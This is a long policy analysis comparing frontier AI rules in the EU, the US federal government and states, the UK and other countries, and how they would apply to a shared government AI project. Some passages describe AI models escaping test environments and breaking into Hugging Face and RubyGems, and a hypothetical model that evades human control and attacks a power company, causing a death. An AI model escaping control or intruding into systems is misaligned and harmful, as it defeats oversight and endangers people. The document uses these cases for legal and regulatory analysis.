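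The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it.

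The accord has no legal force, whereas the EU can fine the same companies (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026). Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. Among the experts they interviewed, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The computer scientist Shri Narayanan was more favourable and thought the accord left companies room to innovate, including in making models safer.

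External audits would still be an advance on most American practice, and Illinois will not require them until 2028. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. Outsiders can check whether developers meet the deadline, but it is still unclear what the auditors will measure or what happens to a company that fails.

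### The administration's case for light rules

The June order attributes America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place". If that is right, a rule that delays American models by several months could harm the country far more than it helps. Trump also credits AI investment with driving growth and the stock market.

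Security is also an argument for lighter rules. The order's stated policy is to put the best and most secure technology to work quickly against threats. AI that can find software flaws can help hospitals, banks and utilities fix them before an attacker exploits them, so slow approval could leave these institutions exposed. The order therefore combines voluntary review with early access for trusted partners and a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about vulnerabilities and repair them.

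The administration objects to state laws because, it argues, companies cannot follow fifty different rulebooks. Some Democrats share this concern. A statement from the office of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, quotes the Democratic congressman Scott Peters supporting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

The state laws are so far close copies of one another, which weakens the patchwork argument. A company that complies with SB 53 has done most of what the other two require, apart from the Illinois audit. The China argument also applies to the administration's own interventions. The five senators warned that customers may turn to Chinese models if American ones are subject to unpredictable, case-by-case restrictions. Anthropic's customers had no time to plan for losing Fable 5, whereas a company can plan around a published 30-day review.

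The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a similar criticism and concludes that only legislation would last, since a president can undo executive measures as easily as make them. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this approach a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House opposes regulation but shapes the industry through decisions about individual companies. A partner joining a project in the United States would therefore have trouble predicting how strict the federal government would be, since it might impose nothing for a year and then shut down a model within hours.

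### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of the three serious proposals for a federal law on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What the government could block | Who would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
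| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Release of a model that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous; in an emergency, any model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Government evaluators inside the companies |

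The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards to replace differing state ones. Obernolte, who led that version, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision. Her text leaves stronger state laws in force, as the other two proposals do, and Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

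Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model, whereas in Europe they only have to notify the AI Office. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This could make the practice more predictable, provided that the criteria for approval were public.

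The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government staff would test models before any deployment, internal or external, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal a "floor" above which states could set stricter rules.

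The draft's weakness is that most of it would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until about the end of 2028.

The November midterm elections improved the prospects for all three. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues reported. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will then decide which bills get hearings and votes. They will also be able to summon company executives and officials.

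However, bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most legislation also needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. On the day of the September accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. A bill with Republican support therefore has a better chance than a stricter one without it, and so far only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican sponsor. The American regime will probably still consist of state laws and executive decisions for most of 2027.

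### The United Kingdom's testing institute without a statute

Britain's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, reasoning that the state had to understand frontier models before it could write sensible laws about them. Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government has still not brought a frontier AI bill to Parliament.

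AISI tests models that companies give it, sometimes before release, and tells the companies and ministers what it finds. It cannot require companies to hand over models or internal documents, fix flaws or delay releases, and it cannot fine them. Companies cooperate because they get skilled testing and early warning of problems, and perhaps because they hope to avoid regulation. A company that expected a bad result could refuse testing. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can compel access but has few people able to evaluate what it obtains.

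Ministers have defended the lack of a statute partly by claiming that Britain does not need one. At the 2026 Labour Party conference, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan claimed that the country had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and could escape human control. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

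The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it can lawfully train on licensed material or its own. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

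Copyright law therefore does little about a model that a company trains abroad and then offers to British users, and it does not require anyone to test whether a model is dangerous. It could be a serious practical obstacle for a shared project with data centres in Britain, but the partners could overcome it by buying licences, which would not make the model safer.

Britain's lack of infrastructure is a better reason for waiting, because rules on training would apply to few training runs there. But a statute could cover models that companies offer or use in the country. AI agents' attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada have added to the pressure for legislation. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suffered an attack in the autumn, and the government suspects that AI tools made it possible.

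On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded with a plan to seek an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out what Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
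- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham hopes to agree these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The announcement contained no frontier AI bill. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI will draft international standards for discussion. The latest budget added £500 million for several purposes, including frontier AI testing and cyber defence.

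The British government intends to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will bring data centres under its rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A joint project's British data centres could then be subject to binding rules on cyberattacks without any binding safety rules for the models inside them.

The usual argument for waiting for international agreement is that Britain is too small to act alone. A company that found British rules burdensome could delay releasing its models there or not release them at all, and British businesses would lose access to tools that their competitors had. Britain might also lose AI investment and the goodwill that gives AISI early access to models. Apple did something similar in February 2025, when it withdrew its strongest encryption option for cloud storage from British users after the government demanded access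 to their data. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its AI models even from the much larger EU, citing uncertainty about regulation.

The strength of this argument depends on what Britain would require. Most leading American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so a British statute that accepted the same documents would add little to their compliance work, and leaving a country of almost 70 million people to avoid it would make poor business sense. Illinois, with fewer than 13 million people, has adopted duties that go beyond California's, although companies would find it harder to withdraw from one American state than from a separate country. Requiring British approval before every release, however, would delay products for the sake of one modest market, and some companies might well skip it. The argument therefore supports coordinating strict rules with other countries, but it is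 a poor reason to have no rules.

A long wait could weaken Britain's negotiating position. If a shared project began before the G20 agreed anything, British negotiators could ask for AISI's excellent testers to evaluate the project's models, but they could not tell their partners that British law required it.

### Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia

Four other likely partners have their own approaches. At the start of 2026 they stood as follows:

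| Country | Main instrument | Binding duties on AI developers? | Specific duties for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Voluntary code for advanced generative AI (2023) | No general AI law | No |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | A duty to cooperate with government policy, without penalties | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Yes | Yes, above a compute threshold |
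| Australia | Existing general laws and voluntary guidance | No general AI law | No |

Canada and Australia have both stepped back from stricter plans. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Australia consulted in 2024 on mandatory guardrails that would have covered general-purpose models, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new safety institute. Japan's law mainly promotes AI research and use. The government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but it cannot fine companies that ignore the advice.

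On that basis, only three of the nine founding countries in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would have binding rules for frontier developers. Germany and the Netherlands are covered by EU rules, and South Korea has its own law. The Korean law requires developers of models above the threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to set up a system for responding to safety incidents. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines during a grace period of at least a year.

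## How the duties differ for one and the same model

From 1 January 2027, a company that offers the same frontier model in the EU, California, New York and the United Kingdom will have legal duties everywhere except the United Kingdom, where it will have only voluntary arrangements. The table below compares these duties and arrangements. The California column follows the statute as reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The New York column follows the bill that amended the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced all the original provisions, so older accounts of the New York law are often wrong.

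| Duty | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can also designate smaller models | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million a year, for most duties | More than $500 million a year, for most duties | None |
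| Safety framework | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where needed to assess or reduce risks | Public | Public, and more detailed | Voluntary |
| Outside evaluation | The Code requires it, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Optional, with the same disclosure | Voluntary testing by AISI |
| Security of model weights (parameters) | Mandatory; the Code lists the minimum attackers to plan for | The developer describes its own practices and must follow them | Same as California | No AI-specific duty |
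| Incident reports | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No AI-specific duty |
| Whistleblowers | EU Whistleblowing Directive; the Code also forbids retaliation | Special protection for staff who handle safety risks | Nothing in the Act; general labour law applies | General employment law |
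| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None |

Most of the detail in the EU column comes from the Code of Practice. Article 55 of the Act itself sets no deadline in days and does not require outside evaluators. The Commission expects a company that has not signed the Code to explain how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, according to guidance quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

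Companies below the $500 million threshold in the two state laws still have some duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about it on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, both states fine only large developers for breaching these duties, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would face no fine under either law. A new joint project with no sales might count as small under this test, even if it had very large data centres.

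Illinois and New York both require a large developer to have a disclosure statement on file, with a penalty of $1,000 a day. The New York rule also covers developing a model in the state, and the statement must name the developer's main owners and contacts.

### What the frameworks have in common

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six are state bills, some of which have become law. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code, a proposal by Anthropic, and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies made voluntarily in May 2024.

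CSIS found that all nine texts give developers four duties: to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. It says the texts are similar because the same companies, experts and civil society groups worked on many of them.

The frameworks disagree much more about which companies have duties, which models and risks are covered, and how much harm makes an event serious. Under the state laws, a catastrophe must kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, whereas in the EU a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment can be a serious incident. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law.

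CSIS relies on the research group Epoch AI's estimates of the number of models. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's threshold covered roughly six times as many models as the American one. Developers often don't disclose their compute figures, so both counts are probably too low.

The frameworks disagree on some important duties, so CSIS slightly oversimplifies when it sums up its findings as agreement on how to govern a model and disagreement on what to govern. Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The state laws require a company to explain how it reviews risk before deployment but do not forbid it from releasing a model it considers too dangerous. An early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden this, but New York's legislators removed that rule. They also removed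 protection for whistleblowers, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

CSIS acknowledges that the duties everyone accepts are only a "minimum common denominator". If the partners in a shared project adopted only those duties, they would have a written framework and a risk assessment for each model, but no rule for when to stop.

### A small developer's model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a start-up with €40 million in annual sales trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and offers it in all four places. The training compute is five times the EU threshold, so EU law presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the start-up must notify the Commission. If it signs the Code, it must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site. It must also evaluate the model, normally with outside help,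 and send the AI Office a model report.

The Code lets a small company write a less detailed model report and ask the AI Office for help giving outside evaluators access. The start-up might also be exempt from the Code's security commitment, since anyone can probably download a more capable model by now. It could try to persuade the Commission that its model is too far behind the frontier to pose a systemic risk.

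There is no such allowance in the maximum fine. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, €15 million is more than 3 per cent of turnover, so the fixed amount applies. In this case, that maximum would equal more than a third of annual sales, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

The same model is at half the threshold in California and New York, so neither state's frontier law applies. Britain has no threshold. The start-up could come under the two state laws later without training a new model, because both count the computation a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the start-up would then have the limited duties of a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue.

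Which threshold is better depends on how capable the model is. If efficient training has brought it close to the frontier, California and New York are overlooking a dangerous model. If it is a year or two behind, the start-up is doing a lot of paperwork in Europe for little gain in safety.

### A large developer's model at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A company with more than $500 million in revenue that trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds every threshold in the table. By the day it releases the model, it must have sent its framework to the AI Office and published it to comply with the two states' laws. It must also give the AI Office a model report and the American public a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk.

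Suppose the model evades human control while working as an agent for a customer and breaks into an electricity company with networks in New York and Spain. It damages equipment beyond repair, causing a power cut. A patient on a ventilator dies, and the power cut is still endangering others when the developer's staff discover the incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

METR lists the Code's deadlines by type of harm, and the state deadlines come from the statutes. If every day counts as 24 hours, which is the cautious reading, the reports fall due as follows:

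| Hours after discovery | Deadline (9 a.m.) | Who must receive a report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Tuesday 2 March | Police or another suitable authority, under both state laws, because lives are at imminent risk |
| 48 | Wednesday 3 March | EU AI Office, because of the damage to critical infrastructure |
| 72 | Thursday 4 March | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 120 | Saturday 6 March | EU AI Office, on the cybersecurity breach |
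| 240 | Thursday 11 March | EU AI Office, on the death |
| 360 | Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The company would probably cover the breach and the death in its first report to the AI Office. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of doing so. No British AI law requires it to tell AISI or ministers anything.

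Developers have longer to report a death under the EU's Code than in New York (ten days rather than three), which fits CSIS's finding that they have longer to report incidents in the EU than under most American bills. But the Code allows a day less than New York for damage to critical infrastructure, and none of its deadlines is longer than California's usual 15 days.

New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, whereas California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers it. If staff had strong evidence on Sunday morning but waited until Monday to confirm it, New York's deadline would be Wednesday rather than Thursday. Early reports are likely to contain mistakes, so both states let developers correct them, and neither punishes reasonable statements made in good faith.

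The duties differ more if thieves copy the model's weights and nobody gets hurt. Under the Code, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. In California and New York, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer need not report it. The thieves could use the model for months before either state found out. Governments in a shared project would surely want to know about such a theft at once, so the state definition would be a poor one to copy.

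### Differences and conflicts

Two rules conflict if obeying one means breaking the other, and merely differ if a company can obey both by following the stricter one. The deadlines in the electricity example merely differ, since the company could meet them all by sending the same facts to every authority within 24 hours.

The same approach works for most of the other duties. A developer could apply the EU's compute threshold everywhere and publish its framework in full, as the American states require. It could follow the Code on outside evaluation and security, and extend California's whistleblower protections to its staff elsewhere. This would cost more than complying with any one law, but some of the paperwork overlaps. For example, both states accept a transparency report within a larger document, such as the "system card" many developers already publish with a new model.

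Incident reports are harder to combine. California and New York can each let developers comply by reporting under an equivalent federal rule, if Congress or an agency creates one. Neither state's law extends this option to reports filed with a foreign regulator.

Both state laws require publication, but they allow a developer to remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. A developer can also remove anything that federal or state law requires it to keep secret. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Neither law mentions the secrets of other countries. If a shared project used classified British or Japanese information, its developer would have to argue that publishing it would endanger public safety or cybersecurity.

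### Could American law keep evaluation details from the EU?

A real conflict is most likely where the EU's AI Office demands something that American law forbids a company to send abroad. This could happen with the model report, or when the AI Office asks to run its own tests on a model.

American export controls would not normally stop a developer from complying by sending its test results to Brussels. They require a licence mainly for items on a government list, and model weights are not on it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Biden administration rule would have added them, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

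The Department of Commerce can impose a new licence requirement on a particular export by sending the company a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters for chip sales to China, but had never issued one as broad as its order of 12 June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order applied to the models, not to reports about them. Anthropic could presumably still have sent the AI Office its test results, but it would have needed a licence to let EU officials test either model. The order covered all foreign nationals, including non-American staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

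Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut off the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to a preview version of Mythos. The European Commission objected that such controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

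The order's legality is doubtful. The export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best reply is that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy (distillation). The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it.

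Giving the AI Office a copy of the weights would probably be a release, so the developer would have a better legal defence if the office tested the model over the internet. But a good defence might not help the AI Office in time. Anthropic complied within hours, and other developers would probably also comply first and argue later.

*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the controls ended on 1 July, a month before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. If the order had lasted into August, the AI Office could have demanded a test that Anthropic was not allowed to provide.

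Some test results could need a licence even without a special order. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's output might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this theory as a justification for the June order, which did not concern particular outputs. The theory is more plausible for a transcript in which a model explains how to produce a weapon.

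The Code requires the samples in a model report to be random, so a developer cannot choose only harmless ones from its tests on chemical and biological weapons. It might have to black out passages or apply for a licence before sending the samples.

**Classified tests.** A developer that learned its results on the US government's classified cyber test could not share them without permission. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a partial solution by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its evaluation methods. A developer could run an unclassified test of similar abilities and report those results to the AI Office, but the office would have to trust that the two tests measured roughly the same thing.

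A signatory that withheld a transcript under the Code's national security exception would still be following the Code. But the exception does not limit the AI Office's powers under the Act. The office could formally request the transcript, then fine the company or restrict the model if the company did not comply. The EU's promise of confidentiality would not solve the problem under American export controls, because sending controlled material to Brussels is already an export.

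The Department of Commerce could prevent most of these conflicts by granting licences. When it partly eased the June order, it dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. If a future order listed the AI Office and AISI in the same way, a developer could let both test its model without breaking American law.

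## Which national laws would reach a shared project

A company that sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States must follow both sets of rules. A project that several governments own, and that may never sell anything, could escape most of those rules. Whether it does depends on what connects it to each country and whether an exemption or immunity applies.

### How a law attaches to a project

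Location is the most familiar reason a national law would apply to a shared project. A data centre in the Netherlands has to follow Dutch rules on construction, electricity and employment, whoever owns it. But laws on frontier models usually depend on where people use or buy the model. The AI Act's duties depend on a model reaching the EU market, and training a model in a Dutch data centre does not by itself place it on any market.

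Ownership can also affect which rules apply. California's SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards its $500 million threshold for large developers, so a new joint venture controlled by a large technology company would count as large from the start. One controlled by governments might not.

Some national laws would reach a shared project through its staff. METR explains that California's whistleblower protections cover employees based in California, and that the EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law. Two researchers who reported the same danger from different offices of one project could therefore have different protection. American export controls can also depend on a researcher's nationality, as they did in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

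### The AI Act's military exemption

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* extends this to any type of entity, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the military part by the EU treaties, under which national security is each member state's own responsibility. (Recitals are the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves.)

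The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so the Act could still apply to civilian use of a shared project's model if a defence ministry and a health service both used it. The exemption also refers only to AI systems, whereas Article 55 sets duties for frontier models. A system is a model together with the software that lets people use it, such as a chat interface or tools for running code. This difference probably matters little if a model has only ever been part of military systems, since nobody has placed it on the civilian market.

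The legal scholar Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the exemption contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which could narrow it in future. Under those rulings, EU law does not cover a security measure that a state carries out entirely by itself, but it does apply when the state imposes duties on private companies in an area that EU law touches. Most of the proposed shared projects would rely on private companies, so calling one a matter of national security might not be enough to exempt it.

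### Research and testing

A separate exemption covers systems and models that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. That regulation defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year.

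By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently when training the next commercial model would be product research, which the exemption does not cover. Pistillo admits that a project's scale is an uncertain guide to whether it is scientific, because the work done at the Large Hadron Collider is also scientific research. The EU's data protection law defines scientific research more broadly, to include applied and privately funded research. Even under a broad definition, a frontier project would struggle to show that research was its model's only purpose if its members also wanted to use the model for public services or defence.

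The third exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system enters service. It became controversial after models escaped from test environments at several companies in 2026. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. The official argued that it could enforce the Act once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

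The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended purpose. An accidental break-in does not fit that definition well, so this limit on the exemption may not help the Commission.

The Commission also argues that a provider's duties apply throughout a model's life, which it described to Soares as running "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If a company later sells the model, the AI Office can reasonably ask how the company managed risks during training. But it is much less clear that these duties apply to a model that never reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no consensus on models still in testing, partly because the Act is a product law built around the moment when a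 product enters the market or comes into use.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers did not settle this. The Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines. In practice, the Commission already expects reports on some accidents during testing. Soares notes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a required report about a May 2026 incident in which models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages.

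Where a company has not released the model, Scannell's reading seems closer to the text. The Commission's reading would cover more accidents, but only after they had caused damage. Even if the Commission's reading prevailed, the AI Office could not use the Act to check a shared project's precautions while its model was still in testing.

### Does the Act cover internal deployment?

Internal deployment usually starts when a developer's staff begin using a model for real work. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo argues that the testing exemption ends at this point, because the developer has put the model to use.

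The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use is strongest for AI systems. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". An American developer that gave its Munich staff an internal coding agent would probably meet this definition. For general-purpose models, however, the Act refers only to "placing on the market", which sounds like a sale or a public release.

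Pistillo suggests two ways around this problem. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines this as making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making a model available includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and a company's own business could count as such an activity. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since their examples include a model "used for internal processes". Pistillo concedes that this reading leaves little difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service.

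The second way, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, takes three steps:

1. To be useful inside a company, a frontier model normally needs an interface, tools and access to data, which make it part of an AI system.
2. The company puts this system into service when its staff in the EU start using it.
3. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system that is in service, so the duties for models apply.

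Pistillo adds that the opposite conclusion would be odd, because the Act would then apply to internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

The opposing view also has good arguments. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97, in a sentence that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, also exempts a model from the duties if its developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

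The European Commission's FAQ applies the same test. The duties cover models used in internal processes if those processes are essential for a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

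This test is more favourable to a government project than to a company. If a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next commercial model, the Commission can argue that the unreleased model is essential to a product. A project that sells nothing and gives its model only to its own researchers could argue that it provides no product or service to anyone. It could also keep its EU staff away from the model, so that nobody in the EU used it. The Act probably covers a commercial developer's internal use of a frontier model in the EU, but may well not cover the same use by a purely governmental project.

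### When American states can regulate federal work

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. The Supreme Court has concluded from this that states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or the people it deals with, a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity. California therefore could not impose its frontier AI law on federal employees who trained a model in a federal laboratory unless Congress allowed it.

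Federal contractors have less protection from state regulation than the federal government itself. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court narrowly allowed a state to require companies that sold alcohol to military bases to label the bottles and report their shipments. The rules made supplying the bases more expensive, but they regulated the sellers rather than the military. But in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Court said that a federally owned facility doing federal work is shielded from direct state regulation, even when a private contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows it.

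*Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014) shows how far a federal contractor can be protected from state law. Federal nuclear research and rocket tests had contaminated the Santa Susana Field Laboratory near Los Angeles, and California passed a law setting stricter clean-up standards for that site alone. The federal appeals court for the western states struck the law down. The court held that California was directly regulating the federal government by prescribing how Boeing, its contractor, had to do the clean-up. It also held that the law discriminated, because the standards did not apply to other sites.

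In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court considered only whether a state law discriminated against the federal government. Washington State had made it easier for workers at Hanford, a former federal plutonium plant, to claim compensation for illness. The law covered only federal contractors' workers and left out comparable workers elsewhere. The Court unanimously struck it down because it singled out the federal government for unfavourable treatment.

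SB 53 passes the discrimination test because it applies to any company that trains a large enough model. A contractor would therefore have to argue that the law regulates federal work directly. That argument would be weaker than Boeing's because California does not set a safety standard for AI models. It requires companies to publish a framework and report incidents, and these duties resemble the labels and shipping reports that North Dakota required.

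The contractor's case would be stronger if federal officials ordered it to run a model that it had to withhold under its own framework. California would then be fining it for following federal instructions. SB 53 largely avoids this problem through its exception for conflicting federal contracts, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. The federal government could therefore free a contractor from many of the law's duties by writing conflicting terms into the contract. If the contract did not cover incident reports, the contractor would probably still have to file them.

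The project's location also matters. A company working in its own Californian data centre would struggle to avoid SB 53 altogether, while one running a federally owned facility could rely on the *Goodyear* case. A contractor might object to the disclosure statement required in New York and Illinois by citing a 1956 Supreme Court ruling that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a company building on an air force base. But Arkansas was judging whether builders were qualified, which the disclosure statements do not do.

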